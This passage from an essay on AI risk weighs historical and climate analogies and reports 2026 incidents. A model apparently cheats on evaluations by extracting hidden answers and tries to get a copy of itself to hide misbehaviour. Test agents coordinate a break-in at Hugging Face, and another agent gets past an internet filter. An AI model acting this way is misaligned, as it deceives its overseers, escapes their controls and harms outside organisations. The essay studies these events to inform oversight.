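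| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Unknown | Partly: most of the work came before the campaign |
| Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partly: reputations were at stake, not lives | Partly: rich countries could stop paying for vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster, and success a global benefit | Partly: much smaller than the risk from AGI | Yes: about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

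MIRI judged the financial crisis similar enough to give "some small reason" for concern about how policymakers would handle AGI. It found smallpox only somewhat analogous and not especially relevant. It set aside climate change, mainly because it expected climate change to do much less damage. MIRI called all these findings preliminary. Sinick's impressions of the financial crisis came from a single book, by Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

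MIRI and Sinick chose the six features themselves, in conversation. They published their correspondence, so others could check the reasoning, but the features describe AGI as people worried about it expected it to be. Somebody who expects slow, visible progress would object to the feature that says the world will have very little experience of AGI when it becomes dangerous. That feature also fits less well now than it did in 2013, when hardly anyone had held a long conversation with a machine. Many millions of people have since done so, although that is not the same as experience with AGI.

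MIRI assigned no weights either. If a full match earns one point and a partial match half a point, the crisis and smallpox each score 3 out of 6, so the list doesn't show why MIRI learned more from the crisis. The explanation is in Sinick's account of why the crisis happened. Powerful people were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters. Some dismissed the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned them about excessive borrowing. Some risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each agency could leave them to someone else. Sinick thought the same failings could keep people from dealing with AI risk. This is the kind of causal argument Bartha asks for, and it is better than the list.

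The financial crisis is only one example of institutional failure. People remember the financial crises that happened and forget those that regulators prevented, so a fair estimate of how often institutions fail has to draw on many cases. MIRI briefly looked at chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and thought governments might have acted surprisingly quickly, but it didn't study the case closely enough to weigh it against the financial crisis.

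The size of the harm is the most doubtful item on the list. It has some relevance, because people try harder to prevent a disaster that might kill them, but MIRI's separate item on personal incentives already covers that motive. Institutions respond to the harm they expect, so officials who thought a huge risk was small would treat it like a small one. A modest chemical spill could be more informative than a world war about how long an agency takes to respond to ambiguous warnings.

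MIRI also applied the test unevenly. It excluded geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, because even the highest estimate of $30 billion a year comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, about a ninth of the roughly $13 trillion cost of the financial crisis. Yet MIRI kept the financial crisis, even though the gap between it and human extinction is vastly greater. If a case had to match extinction, no case in history would qualify, because people survived every past disaster. The size of the harm matters much more for deciding how much to spend on prevention than for choosing analogies.

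### Barnett's objection to AI analogies

People also use analogies to predict how AI systems will behave. They have compared AI to an alien species, a sorcerer's apprentice, an engineered virus and a toaster. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects to most of these comparisons. He accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or convey a picture, but he complains that people then treat the picture as a model of real AI systems when they have no such model.

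Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for their effect. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub, which may seem charming but could attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised mind might be dangerous, but not that this is likely. People who expect AI systems to pursue the wrong goals often cite evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Barnett asks why they don't compare training with how a person learns over a lifetime. He would rather have detailed arguments about AI itself. When people do reason from past cases, he wants them to search for all the relevant ones.

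Some readers replied that Barnett had no real alternative to analogies. The AI systems in dispute don't exist yet, and his own optimistic picture, which he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, also depends on choosing what to extrapolate. Others defended analogies as a quick way to find where two people disagree. One suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain which is closer to the truth.

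That suggestion is good and answers much of the complaint about selective choice, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee sound evidence about AI. A chimpanzee becomes dangerous because of inherited instincts and great strength, and a retriever is safe partly because people bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years. Choosing between the two analogies depends on whether training an AI is more like breeding or taming, and finding that out requires studying how training works. Barnett is therefore right about predictions, but he has a weaker case against using the chimpanzee to suggest that good behaviour during training might not last, a possibility researchers can test on real systems.

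### Manheim's objection to the biorisk comparison

David Manheim, who wrote with Sandberg on the limits of economic value, makes a narrower objection in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. "Biorisk" covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Manheim argues that its differences from AI risk matter more than the similarities:

- Pathogens mostly attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy and political institutions, few of which anyone knows to be robust.
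- The world spends trillions of dollars a year on health and has a treaty against biological weapons. When Manheim wrote, perhaps a few thousand people worked on managing AI risks, with tens of millions of dollars a year.
- Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. AI developers had no comparable standards or reporting body.

Some commenters disputed the biology, noting that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists still can't answer many practical questions without trials. A more important reply was that two things have no overall degree of similarity. Two people may be nearly identical in a discussion of anatomy but very different in one about films. A difference between AI and pathogens therefore matters only if it undermines the point someone is making.

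Manheim answered that people do make the general claim. He doesn't mind people saying that Covid-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. But he objects to the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens, because it doesn't account for any of the specifics.

The commenter has the better account of how analogies work, and it agrees with Bartha's. Manheim's own list shows why. AI and pathogens can attack different things, which is a good reason not to expect an equivalent of a vaccine. But the lack of money, treaties and reporting rules means that the world is poorly prepared for AI. If reporting outbreaks helps to contain disease, the absence of such a system for AI may be a reason to create one. That absence would count against the comparison only if existing institutions made biorisk manageable and AI could never have similar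 ones.

### Six questions to ask of an analogy

These disputes suggest a short test. An argument that fails the test's third question may still give us reason to investigate, but it can't support a prediction.

1. **What is the analogy for?** It may explain an idea, suggest a hypothesis, support a prediction or recommend a policy.
2. **What caused the outcome in the source?** The argument should state the cause and give evidence that it produced the outcome.
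3. **Is there evidence of the same cause in the target?** Similar stakes or a similar appearance are not enough.
4. **Would any known difference break the connection?** Only differences that affect the particular conclusion count.
5. **How did someone choose this case?** A comparable case with a different outcome weakens the argument unless something explains the difference.
6. **What evidence would change the conclusion?** For a policy, this includes evidence about whether it would work and what it would cost if the prediction were wrong.

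## Overshoot as an analogy for AI risk

In 2013 MIRI also asked Jonah Sinick whether anyone can usefully plan for events decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wanted a strong version of the objection to MIRI's work that, even if powerful AI arrives later this century, nobody can know now what to do about it. In emails that Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) published as *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser suggested several past attempts to look far ahead, including *The Limits to Growth*. People often called the book a failed prophecy of doom, but he knew that some academics thought its failures had been exaggerated.

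Sinick dismissed the book before reading it. He thought the modellers had ignored substitution, and he pointed out that none of them was older than about 31 and two had not finished their doctorates. He concluded that the project had been bound to fail and considered his investigation complete. He also counted the book as evidence against MIRI, whose staff were just as young. Muehlhauser asked him to check whether the forecasts had actually been wrong.

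Two weeks later, Sinick had read most of the book and changed his mind. He now found it careful, with few strong claims and a long discussion of substitution, and thought both its critics and its supporters had misrepresented it. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* reported that the book made no significant predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

This corrected a misreading but hardly helped with MIRI's question, because a forecast that runs to 2072 had neither succeeded nor failed by 2013. Sinick was also a little generous about substitution. The passage he summarised argues that pollution would stop growth even if resources were unlimited, which doesn't answer the economists' complaint that manufacturers in World3 never use less of a resource when it becomes expensive. MIRI drew no confident conclusions from the few cases it had examined. A reader of Sinick's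 introduction to the project, *“Can we know what to do about AI?”*, commented that many of the cases were famous because the forecasters had been right, so the ratio of successes to failures meant little.

In *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* (2013), Sinick wrote that *The Limits to Growth*, like MIRI, warned of a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that could arrive with little notice. The book also warned that people expect steady growth and are unprepared for exponential growth, and Sinick suggested looking more closely at what it said about this.

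### The argument from overshoot

Written out in full, the analogy is roughly this:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. Society's capacity to understand and control AI grows more slowly.
3. Evidence of danger comes late, and the response comes later still.
4. Some of the resulting harm cannot be undone.
5. Control may therefore fail before anyone reacts.

The first three premises correspond to the growth, the limit and the delay that cause overshoot in World3. The fourth corresponds to the soil erosion and other damage that can turn overshoot into collapse. Each premise needs evidence about AI itself.

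### How fast capability grows

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

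A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean the model can do any job that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most real work is messier. The times are also based on people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well.

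*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The last column below shows how long each trend would take to get from 320 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Start of trend | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year (factor) | Time to reach a month of work (years) |
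|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17 | 1.2 |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its task suite. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Some of the apparent speed-up in AI progress since 2024 may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered much of that easier range between GPT-4o in 2024, which had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early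 2025. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

But forecasters have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the trend up to 2025 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making forecasts for 2026, the researcher already thought they were much too low.

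By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The following month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The model's horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

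METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving exponentially on some tasks but do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening.

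The first premise therefore holds for tasks that a computer can check, though estimates of the doubling time vary by more than a factor of two. It is much less certain for research and management. The overshoot argument doesn't require exponential growth, only growth that is fast compared with the response.

### AI 2027 and the choice of curve

The shape of the curve matters much more when extrapolating further ahead. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and far surpassing people within about three years. One of the forecasts behind it extended METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

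In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that neither the data nor the authors' arguments justified this curve, and that the curve did much to determine the result. The mathematics supports the second point. If the first doubling takes *d* months, *n* doublings take

10*d*(1 − 0.9^*n*) months

which is always less than 10*d*. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. The table compares this curve with two others that also begin with a four-month doubling.

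| Increase in horizon (factor) | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) | Equal doublings (months) | Each doubling 10% longer (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 40 | 64 |
| About 1 million | 35 | 80 | 229 |

After five doublings the curves are only eight months apart, a gap that is hard to detect in noisy data. After twenty, they are sixteen years apart.

Kokotajlo's group accepted some of the technical criticism but defended the assumption of acceleration. They argued that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure.

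METR's data favour steady doubling so far. For models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR sees no slowdown that would justify fitting an S-shaped curve, and points out that tiny differences in early data would give such a curve very different ceilings. Researchers had the same difficulty telling World3's scenarios apart.

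Later evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at the AI company Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam says that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI are lengthening much more slowly than the scenario projected. They use different measures at different companies, so both could be right.

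### Control has no agreed unit

The second premise compares the growth of two things, but only one of them has been measured. Ecologists can estimate how many deer a range will feed and then count the deer. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much AI capability a society can control.

Partial measures of control include the share of dangerous behaviour that monitoring catches, the time it takes to notice a failure, and the hardest task on which evaluators can test a model. One can improve while another gets worse. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR could not measure the model's capability properly but found OpenAI's record of catching and reporting misbehaviour reassuring, so it is hard to say whether control was falling behind.

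Testing provides one clear example of a lag. METR said in January 2026 that it was working on harder tasks. In May its existing tasks could no longer measure the best model reliably, but it did not publish results from the new tasks until November. For about six months, anyone relying on this measure had only a rough idea of what the strongest models could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

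This supports a weaker version of the premise, that some tools for understanding AI have fallen behind. It doesn't establish that control as a whole is below a safe level, or how far below.

### Late detection and quick responses in 2026

Delays are easier to measure because incidents have dates. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

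OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's failures took longer to become public. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

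The quickest response came in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by the 25th had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

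The delays in these cases range from days to about four months. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during delays of various lengths.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 196 days (factor) | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Five weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Two years | 13 | 48 | 290 |

Emissions in World3 grow by a factor of 2.2 during the 20 years before pollution does harm. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI horizons would grow that much in about five months. Most of the companies' responses took less time than this, but a law that took two years to pass and take effect would be far slower.

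These figures describe how far capability advances while people react. They don't show that capability had already passed a safe level when the delay began.

The companies were also responding to failures that they or their victims could see. OpenAI told METR of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious attempts, but warned that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. The delay before anyone notices a problem with AI could therefore lengthen as the systems become more capable, whereas the time DDT takes to reach fish doesn't depend on how much people know about it.

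A less dramatic delay affected Anthropic's own warning system. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published this on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in its private report and called a higher figure plausible.

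### Harm that cannot be undone

None of these incidents supports the fourth premise. The companies stopped the training runs or tests involved, and civilisation lost none of its capacity to recover. If every failure of control were like these, society could repeatedly exceed a safe level, notice and return below it.

The concern about irreversible harm is reasonable, but it depends on what future, more capable systems could do. A developer can't recall a model once many people have copied it, and an AI system that could defend itself against shutdown might leave nobody able to correct a mistake. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and thought that limited capability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

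The analogy to overshoot is incomplete because AI researchers, unlike ecologists who study eroded soil, have no past case from which to estimate how likely a loss of control is to become permanent, although they can describe how that might happen.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In World3, the resource limit slows growth even if no one decides to slow it. Shortages of chips and power could slow AI in a similar way, but a failure of control would not, because AI systems could keep improving as they became harder to control.

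They might even improve faster if better AI makes researchers more productive and those researchers then make better AI. The most detailed evidence for this positive feedback loop is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models.

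METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

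METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Employees with access to the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated their gains. AI assistance also may not speed up some parts of research as much, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips.

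A positive feedback loop can speed up growth without causing runaway growth. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, capability would double in half the time but then keep growing at a steady exponential rate. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, even as new ideas became harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can develop its successors without people less than a year away. But one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether the speed-up will keep growing or level off.

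Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate worry, but the secrecy also lengthens the delay before governments and independent researchers can recognise a problem.

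The positive loop strengthens the overshoot argument because it would leave people less time to react. But it also weakens the comparison with World3 because AI capability, unlike industrial output in the model, might never fall. World3's curves therefore don't forecast what would happen after people lost control.

### Delay as the common problem

The relationship between speed and delay is the part of the analogy that still holds. In the simple overshoot calculation, overshoot depends on the growth rate multiplied by the response time. If AI research runs twice as fast, people have to notice problems and respond in half the time to keep the same margin. This is true whether capability is close to a dangerous level or still far from it.

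The analogy gives developers a reason to prepare tests before they build the models that need them, and to decide in advance which results would trigger a pause. It also favours giving outside evaluators continuous access, as Anthropic promised in September 2026, instead of an occasional review. The size of an overshoot depends on speed multiplied by delay, so slowing development would also reduce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown after the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The analogy can't settle that disagreement, because it gives no estimate of the danger to weigh against the drawbacks of slower progress.

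Future incidents can show whether the delays are getting shorter. If developers find failures sooner as their models improve, and outside audits uncover few that they missed, the overshoot argument will weaken. A fall in reported incidents would be much less reassuring if auditors kept finding old ones that nobody had noticed.

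## Climate change as an analogy for AI risk

Warnings about AI often use climate change as a familiar comparison, because the evidence for climate change is much stronger than the evidence for the collapse modelled in World3. The comparison can support two separate conclusions. The first is that AI, like greenhouse gases, might do enormous and permanent harm, with a probability that nobody can calculate. The second is that governments could deal with AI through the kinds of panels, limits and treaties they have used for the climate. These conclusions need different evidence, because two very similar dangers could still need different treaties, and a good method of summarising research might work for dangers that have little in common.

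### How similar the dangers are

A power company that burns coal earns all the revenue from its electricity but suffers only a tiny share of the harm, because it can use the atmosphere as a sink for free. AI developers have a similar incentive. They earn the revenue from a more capable model while other people bear much of the risk, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. This is the best-supported similarity, but it is weaker for the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the AI company's executives. Self-interest should therefore restrain them if they believe it could happen.

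The delays in climate change and AI risk have different causes. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and keeps the planet warm long after it is emitted, so the warming so far would persist even if all emissions stopped tomorrow. AI training leaves no comparable stock of pollution. The delays with AI come mostly from the time people take to notice a failure, agree on what it means and respond.

Harm from either climate change or AI could be permanent. Melted ice sheets take thousands of years to regrow, and nobody can recall an AI model once many people have copied it. But the 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, which defends the comparison, concedes that AI might kill everyone, though no plausible amount of warming would.

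People also expect both dangers to have a point of no return. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, compares climate tipping points, beyond which changes become irreversible, with the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves. Climate campaigners have learned to be careful with such thresholds. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of a career in climate work, says many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a single point of no return, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Arguments about the exact arrival date of AGI could cause the same problem. AI may have one real point of no return, when a system could escape human control, but nobody knows where it is.

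Warming is also much easier to measure. Thermometers all over the world record it, while researchers still disagree about how to measure AI capability and have no measure of total AI risk.

The timescales differ as well. The LessWrong post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares estimated dates for climate tipping points with a prediction market's dates for AGI. It places the tipping point for the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe between 2037 and 2055, a range it calls particularly speculative. These dates are too uncertain to establish which will come first, but they suggest that people may have much less time to learn from early mistakes with AI than with climate change.

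### Weitzman's fat-tail argument

A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2009) makes the best-known argument that such extremes should dominate climate policy, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The argument has two parts, one about temperature and one about how people value losses.

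Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedback loops it would be about 1.2°C. Warming also puts more water vapour in the air and melts reflective ice, which adds to the warming. If each degree causes a further fraction *g* of a degree, the total is

*S* = 1.2 / (1 − *g*)

Most climate models leave out the carbon dioxide and methane that thawing soils would release. Weitzman used an estimate that these gases add 0.067 to *g*. That matters little if *g* is small but a great deal if it is already near 1.

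| Warming without the released gases (°C) | *g* | Warming with them (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 22.6 |

Weitzman inferred from 22 published studies a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeded 7°C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeded 10°C. After allowing for the released greenhouse gases, he rounded these to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, within about two centuries. He called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

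The second part starts from the common assumption in economics that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. If *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, an extra unit of future consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*) times as much as an extra unit today, where *η* measures how strongly people dislike risk. With *η* = 2, a plausible value according to Weitzman, an extra dollar is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1 percent of today's level.

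To work out how much people should give up now to have one more unit in the future, an economist averages *C*^(−*η*) over all possible futures. If *y* is the natural logarithm of *C*, the quantity to average is e^(−*ηy*). Suppose *y* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*. The average is then

e^(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2)

which is finite. But nobody knows *s*. Researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into what statisticians call Student's *t* distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the *t* distribution has a fat tail.

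The table compares them for *η* = 2, a mean of 0 and a scale of 1, using a *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The last two columns show the value of an extra unit times the probability density, which is how much each outcome contributes to the average.

| Future consumption (% of today's) | Value of an extra unit (factor) | Contribution if the spread is known | Contribution if the spread is estimated |
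|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 0.005 | 490 million | 4 × 10^−14 | 350 |
| 0.0000002 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 10^−70 | 120 million |

If the spread of possible outcomes is known, the worst outcomes hardly affect the average value of an extra unit of consumption, because probability falls so quickly as outcomes get worse. But if the spread has to be estimated, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls, so worse outcomes contribute more and the average has no finite value. More observations delay this but never prevent it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

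He did not conclude that society should pay an infinite amount. He set a floor on consumption, the level at which people die or civilisation ends, and derived it from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Call this value *λ*. If *λ* is 100, someone would want extra consumption worth about 1 percent of the usual amount in return for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Studies of ordinary risks suggest a value of roughly this size, and Weitzman thought it should be much higher for the end of civilisation. With *η* = 2, his equations imply that people should be willing to give up a share

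*w* = *λq* / (1 + *λq*)

of their consumption to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | Share worth giving up if *λ* = 100 (%) | If *λ* = 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 50 |
| 1 in 200 | 33 | 83 |
| 1 in 20 | 83 | 98 |
| 1 in 5 | 95 | 99.5 |

The 83 percent in the last column is Weitzman's example. The floor replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number depends heavily on *λ*, which nobody knows how to measure for a whole civilisation.

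### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that economists should choose their probability distributions more carefully, but argued that the theorem's conditions are narrow and often do not hold. He expanded this reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), pointing out that the usual formula for utility implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

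Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already applied this objection to Nordhaus's own climate model. The model used the same formula, so if the formula gives absurd answers for extreme losses, Nordhaus's results also depend on an assumption that nobody has tested for such losses. Weitzman added that he cared more about the underlying idea than about its mathematical form. In 800,000 years, carbon dioxide had never risen by more than 25 parts per million within a thousand years, but it had just risen by more than that in ten. He thought an economic model that treated such a change as routine must be leaving something out.

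They also disagreed about how hot the world could get. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman had combined the 22 studies wrongly and that the Antarctic ice record rules out a sensitivity above about 12°C. He thought the theorem no longer applies if warming has a firm upper limit. Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature sets no useful limit on the damage, because nobody knows what even 10°C would do to civilisation. Later evidence has lowered the estimated chance of very high sensitivity. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged a sensitivity of 2 to 5°C very likely, which leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman had put that chance on more than 7°C.

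Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its former level is proportional to *c*^*a*. The average that Weitzman calculated is finite if *a* is greater than *η*. In records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods. Nordhaus estimated *a* at about 4.2 for these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He concluded that with *a* at 3, the theorem would apply only if *η* were at least 4, which he considered implausibly high. His threshold appears to be too high by one, because he used an exponent estimated from cumulative probabilities in a condition for the probability density. The average is still finite when *η* is 2, but for the worst disasters *a* exceeds *η* by only about 0.4, which is small compared with the error in his estimate.

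A more serious limitation of the records is that a country in ruins can still import food, receive aid and send refugees abroad, which would be impossible if the whole world were in ruins. The records also contain no case in which civilisation ended, so they provide little evidence about the losses that matter most in Weitzman's argument.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't model the effect of any policy. If an asteroid were too large to deflect, the expected loss might be enormous, but spending money on deflection would still be pointless. A policy's value depends on how much it reduces the probability or severity of a disaster. A huge expected loss is a reason to look for an effective policy, but it doesn't establish that a particular proposal would work.

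### Fat tails and AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both listed AI among other possible catastrophes. Weitzman mentioned "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus "robotic enslavement". A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, compares AI risk with climate change in detail. Its author calls AI "climate change on steroids" because both risks are global and possibly existential and irreversible, but AI catastrophes might come within several years. He or she cites a later paper by Weitzman for the principle that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify an aggressive response, and calls on Congress to pass binding rules.

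Weitzman (2014), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, wrote that if the tail of bad outcomes is fat enough and people are sufficiently averse to risk, the insurance value of cutting emissions "could in theory" strongly influence the price of carbon. Applying this argument to AI requires some reason to think that the tail is fat and that the proposed rules would make it thinner.

The fat-tail argument suits AI better than climate change in one respect. Even a very sensitive climate would take a long time to reach its highest temperatures, because the ocean warms slowly. *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*, a blog post about a paper on this delay, explains that the delay affects how much weight policy should give to the possibility of extreme warming. Economists also give less weight to later losses. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss in 200 years counts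 for about 1/370 as much as the same loss today, and a loss in ten years for about three-quarters as much. An AI catastrophe might come soon enough for discounting to make little difference.

The probabilities are much harder to establish. Weitzman judged how fat a tail was by how much theory and past observation could narrow it. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know how often they hit the earth, and less about genetically modified crops, because evolution has tried countless combinations of genes. By this test AI has a fat tail, since nobody has built a superintelligent system, but ignorance alone would give almost any new technology one. For the climate, Weitzman also had measurements of greenhouse gases and a physical mechanism that produces extreme warming. The nearest equivalent for AI is the record of models that escaped restrictions or concealed misbehaviour, which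 shows that control can fail but not how often a failure would become a catastrophe.

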